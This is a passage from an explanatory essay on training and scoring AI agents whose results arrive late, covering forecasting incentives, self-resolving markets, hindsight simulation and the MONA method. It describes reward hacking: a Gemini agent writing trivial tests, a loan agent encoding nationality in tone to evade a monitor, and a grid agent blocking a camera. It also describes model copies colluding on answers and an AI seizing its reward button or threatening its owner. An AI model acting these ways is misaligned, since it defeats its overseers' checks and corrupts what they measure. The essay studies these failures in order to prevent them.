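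With real erasures, the oracle learns only from questions whose answers are hidden. If one answer in twenty is hidden, 500 training examples require 10,000 questions. After an erasure, people also have to behave as if they had never asked. A hospital that wants to know whether a treatment works, for example, must still test it, or there will be no outcome to score.

People will be tempted to ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle can anticipate this and will then forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Each oracle can therefore influence the outcome indirectly through the other. This could also happen by accident if several companies ran their own oracles and hid answers at different times. To prevent it, they would have to use the same random draws to decide when to hide answers.

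The guarantee also requires that nobody can manipulate the automatic system that looks up the outcome. A human resolver could replace that system only if the resolver, and everyone whose reports the resolver reads, had never seen the forecast. This is possible when the forecast is a probability in a sealed file, but not for the flood agent, because the council can't hide a year of drain clearing from the city or observe how the city would have managed without it.

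### Asking about each possible decision

A forecast usually changes the outcome by changing what somebody does, so one can ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of the outcome for each decision people might make. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. If officials respond to a forecast of many infections by imposing distancing, which prevents the infections, and to a forecast of few by doing nothing, any single forecast will be wrong. But a forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it.

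Conditioning the forecast on the decision works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through that decision. If the public reads an infection forecast and stays home, the forecast still affects infections after officials have decided. Boeken and colleagues prove that if designers know only which variables can influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

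The forecaster can still influence which decision people make. Suppose a council wants a job done on time and must choose between contractor A, who has a 50 percent chance of finishing on time, and contractor B, who has a 25 percent chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the council hires A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A only a 20 percent chance and reports B's honestly, the council hires B and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because A never gets the job.

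The example is adapted from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem when there is one forecaster and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. The council could solve it by choosing at random, with each contractor having some chance of being hired, and giving more weight to scores for unlikely choices. But it would then sometimes have to hire a terrible contractor, and Hudson points out that people often can't commit to that.

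### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each one for being more accurate than the others:

score of forecaster i = s(forecast of i) − average of s(forecasts of the others)

Here, s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule in which higher scores are better, applied only to the decision the council actually made. The scores always add up to zero, so if the council hires the more predictable contractor, forecasting becomes easier for everyone and the advantage cancels out.

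The main theorem covers a council that considers only the most favorable forecast for each option and then picks the option with the best of these forecasts. With at least two forecasters, honest reporting by all of them is an equilibrium, so none could do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the council picks the option it would have picked if it had known the truth, and every forecaster reports honestly about that option.

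In the contractor example, if both forecasters say that A has a 20 percent chance, the council hires B and both expect a score of zero. If one forecaster instead gives A's real chance, the council hires A, and under the Brier score that forecaster expects to gain 0.09 at the other's expense. Overstating B's chances doesn't work either. The council would hire B because of the inflated forecast, and the other forecaster would gain by giving B's real chance.

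Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can provide this guarantee, so a developer who wants it has to build in the competition deliberately. The council can avoid comparing every pair of options by dividing the options into two groups, asking for forecasts about each group, and repeating this with the better group, so 1,024 options take ten rounds.

In a small experiment, neural networks forecast which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated decision maker relied on their forecasts. With ordinary training, the networks became most accurate about the actions that the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When networks trained against a copy of themselves, their accuracy kept improving, both for the actions taken and across all actions,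 and so did the decision maker's results. A second test started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. The most effective method was to randomly switch off parts of a network so that it produced two different forecasts, which then competed with each other. This removed the manipulation faster and more fully than training on forecasts that couldn't affect anything.

The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If they disagree, each gains from pushing the world toward its own forecast. When s is the Brier score with its sign reversed, the expected score of the first of two forecasters is

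p₂² − p₁² + 2q(p₁ − p₂)

If the forecasts are 80 and 60 percent, the first forecaster gains 0.04 for every ten percentage points it adds to the event's probability. It gains just as much by persuading the resolver to declare that the event happened. A zero-sum score stops a forecaster from profiting by making the world easier for everyone to predict, but it would still have rewarded the people who threatened Fabian for getting the verdict they wanted.

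Collusion is a subtler problem. Forecasters who agree on a lie don't change their total score, which is always zero. If they have even a slight interest in the council's choice, they can pursue it without lowering that total, as long as nobody breaks the agreement. By the theorem, each of them would gain by breaking it. Two copies of one model might not, if each expects the other to act as it does. In the experiment, the training method treated the rival's forecast as fixed, so it rewarded a network for breaking such an agreement. The experiment doesn't settle how a capable model would behave after training if it recognized its rival as a copy.

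### Charging only for the error

The Brier score creates an incentive to influence the outcome only through its second term, the event's unpredictability. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the forecaster only for the first term, which they call the divergence between the forecast and the event's actual probability once the forecast is made. In the fuel example, the honest forecast of 2/3 would then receive no penalty, and the false certainty would receive a penalty of 0.01.

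To work out that charge, somebody needs to know the true probability after people have heard the forecast, and one outcome reveals very little about it. With several outcomes, the designer can estimate the charge. If the event happens in a share p̂ of n similar cases after a forecast f, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce, so the estimate is right on average. Two cases for each possible decision are enough in principle, but the charge is then very noisy. Even if ten similar towns heard that a fuel shortage was certain, the estimated charge would be zero about 74 percent of the time. Honest forecasts still score better on average, which is enough for a risk-neutral forecaster.

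Many important forecasts concern events that happen once. The council has one city, one flood program and one panel, and it can't treat different cities as repetitions unless the forecast affects them all in the same way. The method also gives the forecaster no reason to choose between some forecasts even when people would strongly prefer one. All three self-consistent forecasts of the bank run receive no penalty, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. A lie about contractor A no longer improves the forecaster's score, but it isn't penalized either if the council hires B. And if the forecaster has persuaded the resolver who judges all the cases, the estimate measures only how well the forecast matches the resolver's opinion.

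Boeken and colleagues' second solution, for cases where somebody acts on the forecast, is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out and add an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse decision worthwhile. If the council valued an on-time job at 1 and a late one at 0, hiring B instead of A would reduce the forecaster's main reward by 0.25 on average, so a bonus of at most 0.2 couldn't make lying worthwhile. This is attractive when success is easy to measure, but for the flood program, the council would again need a panel to judge how well things went.

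### Markets that settle themselves

Some questions never get a reliable verdict, such as how many lives a policy saved compared with a policy that nobody tried. One response is to reward people for agreeing with one another. For example, two players might label the same picture and earn a reward if their labels match. But a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx," because the other player probably won't know the species. More careful schemes, known as "peer prediction," use other people's reports to reward honest reporting.

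Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters report one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. If a forecaster moves the probability of "yes" from p to p′ and the last forecast is r, the payment is

r · log(p′/p) + (1 − r) · log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Forecasters are scored against the market's last forecast, without anyone checking the actual outcome. A forecaster who moves the market from 50 to 70 percent earns about 0.17 if the last forecast is 80 percent and loses about 0.17 if it is 40 percent.

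Two features protect the market from manipulation by its participants. First, it closes at random, with the same small probability after every report, so nobody knows who will report last. Second, the last k forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid by comparison with someone at least k places later. If the designers want to pay an average of 20 forecasters by comparison and set k at 5, they set the chance of closing after each report at 4 percent. Any given forecaster then has about an 18 percent chance of getting the flat fee.

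The gap of k places matters because the payment rule has the same flaw as the Brier score. It pays more when two forecasts agree on near-certainty than when they agree on 60 percent, so a forecaster would like to push the last forecast toward an extreme. Each later forecaster brings new evidence, which dilutes this influence, and the number needed depends on how informative their evidence is. Suppose that every possible piece of evidence has at least a 10 percent chance of turning up, and that each forecaster's evidence is weak, with an overlap of 0.9 between what they would see in a "yes" world and a "no" world (at 1, the evidence is worthless). Srinivasan and colleagues' bound then requires 52 later forecasters to keep the distortion below one percentage point. With an overlap of 0.7, it requires 16.

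With enough later forecasters, honest reporting is an equilibrium. This assumes that forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, that their evidence is independent given the true answer, and that they share a prior. A shared prior means that before seeing any evidence, they all assign the same probabilities to the answer and to every piece of evidence anyone might see, and all know this. Forecasters who only repeat the previous report earn nothing, because they don't improve on it. But everyone swapping "yes" and "no" is also an equilibrium, and if the market starts at 50 percent, the swapped forecasts earn the same as honest ones.

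### How well do such schemes work?

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes of this general kind and concludes that they can't yet be recommended for practical use, because the evidence is sparse and participants often don't understand the rules. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, people who played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. People paid a flat fee were more honest. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and honesty took no effort, which favored the flat fee. Still, Lehmann finds that no existing scheme fully resists collusion.

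Two trials tested markets that settle on their own prices. In the first, these markets were as accurate as ordinary prediction markets at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants failed a test of the rules. In the second, which had only 78 participants, the self-settling markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. A related experiment by Karger and colleagues was more encouraging. People paid for predicting the forecasts of a proven group were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the outcomes. They may have assumed that the experts would be right, which is a good reason to be honest but wouldn't apply in a market where everyone is equally expert.

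Brown and McCormick (2026) argue in *Carroll Mechanisms* that self-resolving markets need traders to share a prior. They imagine two groups of traders with different priors, each of which dismisses the other's reports as noise. If the last trader comes from the first group, that group's prior determines what everyone earns. Members of the second group would lose money by reporting honestly, so they would start to take the first group's views into account. For example, suppose a trader believes an event has a 30 percent chance of happening, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the last forecast will be 80 percent and a 30 percent chance that it will be 30 percent. That trader does best to report 65 percent.

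The argument is informal, and it establishes less than the word "necessary" might suggest. It shows that honesty isn't guaranteed when priors differ, and Brown and McCormick suggest that groups with very similar priors might remain fairly honest. But on contested questions, such as whether a city is "ready" for a flood, people often disagree because they start from different assumptions. The market would then reward them for guessing which side will have the last word, much as UMA rewards its voters for guessing the majority.

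### A market full of copies

Copies of one AI model would meet the assumption of a shared prior better than people do, but they would meet the assumption of independent evidence less well. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so an error or exaggeration by an early copy could persist through the last one.

The copies could also coordinate on a convenient answer, perhaps without exchanging a message, since each can work out what it would do in another's place. The payment rule rewards this. Suppose a market starts at 50 percent and the evidence justifies 70. If the forecasts settle at 70 percent, the payments total about 0.08, but if the copies move to 99 percent and stay there, the payments total about 0.64. The first copy to move collects most of this, and later copies have no reason to move back because they expect the last one to stay at 99 percent too. The copies would do equally well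 by settling on 1 percent, so they could choose whichever answer they preferred. If the question is whether a flood program run by another copy has succeeded, they may well prefer "yes."

The trials that Lehmann reviews used people, so they don't show whether models would do this. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that designers could put trusted forecasters at the end of the market. This would break up the coordination, but those forecasters would then be the resolvers, and somebody would have to keep them independent.

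For questions that someone can answer at a price, checking a random sample is better. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if forecasters know only that their forecasts might be checked. The council could ask for forecasts on a thousand pumps, wait until they were all in, and then draw fifty pumps for an engineer to test. It would pay only for those fifty. The copies would gain nothing by agreeing with one another, and the council could spend its whole budget for independent judgment on fifty good tests.

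## Can agents be trained on real-world results that arrive months later?

An engineer's tests of fifty pumps would give the council reliable results, but developers would still have to use those results to improve the agent's behavior, and the agent may have taken the steps that mattered months earlier. Researchers have successfully trained forecasting agents on results that arrived a day later. They have also trained models on past events, which requires no waiting. None of the experiments described here updated a model on a verdict that came months after the model acted.

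### Store the steps, wait, replay them

Ordinary training software runs a task, scores it and adjusts the model in one continuous run. *FutureWorld* delays the scoring and adjustment until the outcome is known. At 20:00 each day, its software gives an agent 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84 to 85°F. The agent searches the web at least once and states a probability. The software saves the question, the searches and their results, and the forecast. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up what happened, computes the reward (the negative of the Brier penalty) and attaches it to the saved steps. It then replays those steps through the training algorithm to adjust the model.

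The agent attempts each question four times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose the event happens after forecasts of 90, 70, 60 and 20 percent. The rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.64, and their average is −0.225. The first three rewards are above the average, so training makes the searches and reasoning behind those forecasts more likely. It makes those behind the last forecast less likely. A hard question doesn't count against any attempt, because all four faced the same question.

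The questions draw on 72 websites. The software discards a question if it can't find the outcome at the scheduled time. Over five days, it discarded an average of 36 percent of the questions. Discarding attempts can teach an agent to spoil the ones it expects to lose, as Composer did with its broken tool calls. But here the agent can't stop a website from publishing a result, and an invalid forecast earns −1, the worst possible reward.

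The researchers trained three open models with three to eight billion parameters for eight days. They tested the original models and every daily version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while Brier penalties and calibration errors fell. The trained agents also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they hadn't been trained on, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But the agents could look up odds on Polymarket and similar sites, so some of them may have learned mainly to find and copy the crowd's forecast.

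The flood agent could practice this way on questions that resolve quickly, such as how high the river will be tomorrow. The software could store the agent's steps for a year just as easily, but developers may not keep a model that long.

### Training on the past

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoid the wait by using past events. They freeze a collection of news articles at a date between July 2024 and January 2025, write a question about what happened next, and show the forecasting model only the earlier articles. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determines the outcome from later articles. It never sees the forecasts, and training doesn't change it. The forecasting model's reward is the logarithmic score.

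They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 such questions. They then tested it on two sets of later questions: 293 that people wrote for Metaculus and 500 that their own method generated. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, generated |
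|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Always answering 50 percent would give a Brier penalty of 0.25, and the untrained model did barely better. Training cut its penalty on the Metaculus questions by 27 percent and its calibration error by about half. Better calibration alone probably explains a good part of the improvement, since stating extreme probabilities too often can add a lot to the penalty.

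Later work had similar results. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let an agent run its own searches on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with filters blocking anything published after each question's cutoff. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and the agent learned to search less, going from 3.8 attempts per question to 2.25. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, where lower is better. That difference is too small to mean much, but the agent cost about a twentieth as much to run. The choice of scoring rule doesn't seem critical. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several as training rewards, and every trained version had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model.

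*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model trained on past events may have seen the resolved questions in its pretraining data, so it may be remembering the answers instead of predicting them. Turtel and colleagues guard against this by using only events after the model's knowledge cutoff. A model trained on Polymarket's rulings also learns to predict how UMA's voters will rule, including their mistakes. For example, if the training data included the Ukrainian minerals contract, the model would be rewarded for predicting "Yes."

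For the flood program, the council could train a model to predict storm damage, using records of what other cities had done by a certain date and how much damage the next big storm caused there. If the model's prediction for this city became the agent's reward, the agent could exploit the model's errors, as an idea generator could exploit errors in Kale and colleagues' citation model.

### When the outcome depends on the model

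Turtel and colleagues describe their method as learning from outcomes that are "independent of the model." This is true for past events and for live forecasts that nobody acts on. The agents in FutureWorld, for example, could only search and answer, and their answers had no effect on the weather in Dallas.

An outcome can be independent of the forecaster and still be judged incorrectly. Turtel and colleagues describe their resolver's errors as noise because the resolver never sees the forecasts. The forecaster therefore can't persuade the resolver, but if the resolver consistently mistakes an announced merger for a completed one, the forecaster can learn to predict that mistake.

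The premise that outcomes are independent of forecasts weakens once people read the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues give a court decision as an example of an independent outcome, but if both sides read a forecast that the plaintiff will win, they may settle, and the court will never decide. A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this, because it can reward a forecaster for making events more predictable. Turtel and colleagues trained only on past events, but they say that learning from deployed models is "under active exploration." For deployed models, they would have to check case by case that the outcome is independent of the forecast.

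Rewarding only forecast accuracy fails for an agent that also acts. Suppose the flood agent forecasts that pump 12 will fail Thursday's test and then cancels the repair. The forecast comes true because the pump is still broken. Causing a failure is usually easier than preventing one, so an agent rewarded only for accuracy would have reason to neglect pumps. The council should give the forecasting to a separate system that controls no budget or contractors, and reward the flood agent for pumps that work. The software can still store the agent's steps and fill in the reward later. But the agent is now supposed to affect the outcome, so whoever tests the pumps has to be independent of the agent.

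### Showing the judge a simulated future

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate consequences instead of waiting for them or looking for them in the past. They show the simulated consequences to the judge before the judge gives a rating.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer has only a 10 percent chance of having it. A suitable purchase is worth 0.8 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. An honest chatbot talks the shopper out of buying, for a value of 0. A flattering one makes the shopper 95 percent sure that the television is suitable. If the shopper rates the chat right away, the rating reflects what the shopper now expects:

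0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71

A simulator that ignores the sales talk and works from the real odds produces outcomes worth, on average,

0.10 × 0.8 − 0.90 × 1 = −0.82

Hindsight feedback therefore favors honesty instead of the flattery that foresight feedback encourages. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator needn't be perfect. As long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, a false claim can't improve the simulated result. The chatbot could still gain by steering shoppers toward products that the simulator overrates.

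Liang and colleagues tested this with two small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers and simulated what happened to them. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Both rose during training on simulated hindsight. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the service, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

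| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterward | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were almost equally pleased with both chatbots at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second. But the first left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The effect on flattery in general looks much smaller. On a standard sycophancy test, the rate was 68.5 percent for the original model, 70.0 percent after training on immediate ratings, and 66.7 percent after hindsight training.

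The shopping task also suits the method unusually well, because a product either has the feature or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions with many stages. People who bought nothing also got no further information, so this kind of hindsight wouldn't expose a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase. MONA takes the opposite approach and has judges approve each action before anyone sees its results.

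Simulated hindsight could help the flood panel a good deal, because a real flood probably won't test the city before the panelists give their marks. They could first watch a simulation of what a fifty-year flood would do to the city in its present state. The simulator would have to use an engineer's measurements of the drains' condition. If it used the agent's records, one false inspection entry would keep a simulated street dry, and the panelists would probably find the simulation more convincing than any letter. The agent should also have no access to the simulator, or it could clear only the drains that the simulator includes.

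### A button that someone presses a year later

People could also judge an AI on real consequences by promising it a reward and taking a long time to decide whether it has earned it. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines an AI that has learned to want a human to press a button. Its owner gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if the AI turns the money into $1 billion. The owner will withdraw the billion and then wait a year while lawyers and accountants look for lawbreaking or "any other funny business." The owner alone decides what counts as such, and the AI can ask about this in advance. The year also gives the police and the public time to notice harm.

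In this design, the late reward motivates the AI rather than teaching it skills. The owner presses the button a few times early on, in plain view, so that the AI comes to want it pressed and to trust the owner's promises. After that, the AI works toward the next press as an employee works toward a bonus. Byrnes is describing a future kind of AI that keeps learning and planning as people do, and thinks a few presses would be enough.

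Byrnes also calls this "a terrible plan." An AI that can make $1 billion can probably find other ways to get the button pressed. It could deceive the accountants or threaten the owner. It could also take control of the button, and would then have an incentive to stop anyone from taking it back. The AI could even plan around the waiting period, since harm that surfaces in month thirteen wouldn't reduce its reward.

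Byrnes and the people commenting on the post consider several ways to delay this:

- *Guard the reward.* Bostrom proposed replacing the button with secret numbers that the owner could destroy if the AI tried to seize them. The AI would get these tokens often, and each would be worth far more to it than all the later ones, so it wouldn't risk the next token for a long-term scheme. With a year between tokens, however, a long-term scheme may be the best way to get the next one. Byrnes thinks the tokens are only slightly better than a button.
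- *Hide the reward.* The owner could pause the AI, score its work and resume it with the reward already delivered, so that it never sees a button to covet. Byrnes expects that it would learn to value seeming to do the task, and would still seek power.
- *Use a second AI.* One copy could propose a plan and another could attack it. But both copies want their buttons pressed, so they have a shared interest in taking over the buttons.
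- *Shorten the horizon.* One commenter would train the AI to care only about reward within the current episode, which could make it less inclined to seize the reward process. It would then have no reason to care about a press that came a year after the episode ended.

None of these replies removes the objection. Byrnes makes the more limited claim that the button could get useful work out of an AI that can't yet steal the button or manipulate its owner. No one knows how long that period would last, and an owner who misjudged it might not be able to correct the mistake.

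The flood council could announce that it will mark the program a year after it ends, once auditors have looked for bribes and invented inspections. That would deter misconduct that leaves traces, such as a bill for a repair that never happened, but not flattery, which leaves auditors nothing to find. The council would also learn little about the flood defenses from the extra year. In a comment on another essay, Byrnes argues that people usually notice bad work eventually, with exceptions such as bridges, where failure is far off and catastrophic. Flood defenses are another exception. The chance of a fifty-year flood in two years is about 4 percent, and the council would have to wait about 35 years for an even chance of seeing one.

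### Few verdicts, old models and thousands of steps

Byrnes made that comment in reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), which points out that training on very late rewards takes a lot of time and that such data can be scarce. Byrnes answered that people went to the moon without having practiced on earlier moon landings. That is a fair point about ability, since an agent may carry skills from short tasks into long ones, but it is less reassuring about aims. A few button presses might teach an AI to want the button pressed, but they can't teach it everything the council means by a city that is ready for a flood.

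Verdicts that depend on later human judgment are very scarce. FutureWorld used 4,000 questions in eight days. If a hundred cities each ran a flood program that produced one verdict a year, they would need about 51 years to match the 5,120 questions in Future-as-Label.

The verdicts would also come too late to train the model whose work was judged. By December, the developer will probably have replaced the model that began work in January, and the new model might never make the same choices. A standard correction weights each stored run by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. These weights become useless over long runs, because one run could easily outweigh all the others combined. If the new model were 1 percent likelier to take each of 1,000 recorded steps, the run's weight would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it were 1 percent less likely to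 take each step, the weight would be about 0.00004.

Even with the right model and plenty of runs, training has to work out which steps earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on it and reports that language-model agents commonly take 10 to more than 100 turns before receiving a single final reward. Basic methods give every step in a run the same credit, so in a failed run, one bad tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of good ones after it.

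The more decisions a final score depends on, the more runs it takes to detect the effect of any one of them. Suppose the score depends equally on N decisions that vary independently from run to run. The correlation between each decision and the score is then 1/√N, and it takes about 4N runs to tell its effect from chance. That is about 256 runs for a coding task with 64 decisions, and about 4,000 runs, each lasting a year, for a flood program with 1,000 decisions.

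Studying the records more closely may not help. Suppose the agent phones a contractor whenever the foreman is on duty and never otherwise, the log doesn't show when the foreman is on duty, and the drains always get cleared. The calls may have been essential on the days the agent made them, or they may have made no difference, and a call on any other day would have ruined the job. Zhang proves that in cases like this, the log isn't enough to determine even whether the calls help or hurt on average. The reliable method is to restore the situation just before a step, try something else and compare the results, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real city.

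Developers can shorten the wait for feedback by dividing a task into milestones. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) did this for agents in simulated environments. It gave credit for progress within each part, so a failure near the end no longer counted against good early steps. On long household tasks, the success rate rose from 53.5 to 92.9 percent. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead works backward from the final result to judge individual steps. For the flood agent, "main culvert cleared" would be a sensible milestone, but someone independent would have to certify it, and the council would need many such certificates.

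### Why quick ratings win

A developer who faces these costs can instead collect a thumbs-up in seconds. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have done this with chatbots that give personal advice. The outcome that matters, whether a person's life goes better weeks or months later, is hard to observe, so training relies on substitutes such as engagement and perceived helpfulness. In their example, a user keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, and no single rating would penalize it, but over several weeks it keeps the user from facing the truth.

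Anderson and colleagues suggest three replacements, in order of cost. Raters could check each reply for behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Developers could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or they could follow up with users and prefer whole conversations that led to less regret. The first two are still quick substitutes for later outcomes, though probably better ones. Critics might say that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and want it to be voluntary and minimal, but reply that engagement also shapes people's lives, and nobody audits the results. Their paper reports no experiment, so it leaves open whether enough users would answer.

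They also mention a technique that gives an agent early feedback without changing which behavior is best overall. Let Φ be an estimate of how well things are going. After each step, the agent receives an extra reward of

Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

These extras add up to minus the starting estimate, whatever the agent does, if there is no discounting and Φ is set to zero at the end. Suppose an inspector estimates the city's readiness every month, and in June the agent tricks the inspector into raising the estimate from 50 to 70. The agent gains 20 points in June and loses them by December. An agent whose training counts December in full gains nothing from the trick, but one trained on a shorter horizon would keep the June points because its training wouldn't count the later loss. The council would get monthly feedback for training, but the agent's total would still depend on the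 panel's final mark, which the agent could still try to influence.

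## Can approval given in advance replace a later verdict?

Monthly estimates from an inspector would give the flood agent feedback sooner, but the agent would still be working toward the panel's final mark. A more drastic remedy is to leave the final mark out of training. An overseer scores each step by how useful it is likely to be, and later rewards don't affect how training treats earlier steps. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this in January 2025 in *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," because training is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead.

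### Two objectives

In state sᵢ, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

A MONA agent learns to maximize

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns which ones are worthwhile from the overseer's predictions rather than from trying them and seeing the resulting rewards.

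Suppose that in April the flood agent can either clear a culvert or hold a reception for residents, some of whom may end up on the panel. A board of overseers rates the culvert at 8 and the reception at 1. The culvert would add 5 points to the December mark, and the reception would add 15. If training sums the rewards without discounting, the reception scores higher, 16 to 13, even though the total includes the board's ratings. Under MONA, the culvert scores higher, 8 to 1.

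Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to state the difference as a theorem about control incentives. In the diagram for ordinary training, each action affects its immediate result and, through it, every later state, and each of those states affects a reward that counts. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. In the MONA diagram, the action still affects later states, but no reward after the current step counts, so the agent has a control incentive only over the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval.

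So a flood agent trained this way gains nothing in April by making the board friendlier for May, but it still gains by making the April plan look better than it is, because April's approval counts.

### Tests, loans and a camera

In the two experiments with language models, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards at each step. The only difference was whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

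One experiment had Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did much better on hidden tests. A penalty for long code somewhat encouraged the cheating by favoring trivial solutions.

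In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, the "right" answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

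The ordinary agent scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It described the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English, then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed near 0.4, and the change did not affect it.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. The monitor evidently contributed little, so the loan experiment is good evidence for cutting off later rewards but weak evidence that approval can teach an agent anything useful.

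The third experiment tested approval more directly. On a grid of sixteen squares, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to deliver only one. If the agent first blocked the camera with one of the two boxes, it could deliver both. The approval measured how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position, and the researchers varied the accuracy of the approval and the agent's horizon.

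With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but even with a lot of noise, it mostly did the job without cheating at some horizon. Very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe, but designers of a real system won't know how many steps the easiest trick takes.

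Retraining with MONA also worked on an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time. The method can therefore correct this behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

The researchers chose these tasks because cheating would be easy to see in them. They had also built a fourth task, in which they expected ordinary training to make two bidders collude at auctions, but no stable collusion appeared, so the task couldn't test MONA. Both tasks that used language models had only two steps, far fewer than a year of flood preparation would involve.

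Little follow-up work has appeared. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the camera grid again. In the original team's released data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the accurate approval with small learned models that estimated whether a move belonged to intended or cheating behavior. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the job only 11.9 percent of the time.

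This might mean that imperfect approval is safe but uninformative. It might also mean very little, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has few chances to cheat. The important practical question is whether a fallible overseer can teach an agent to be competent without also teaching it to cheat, and that is still open.

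### When approval came from playing the plan forward

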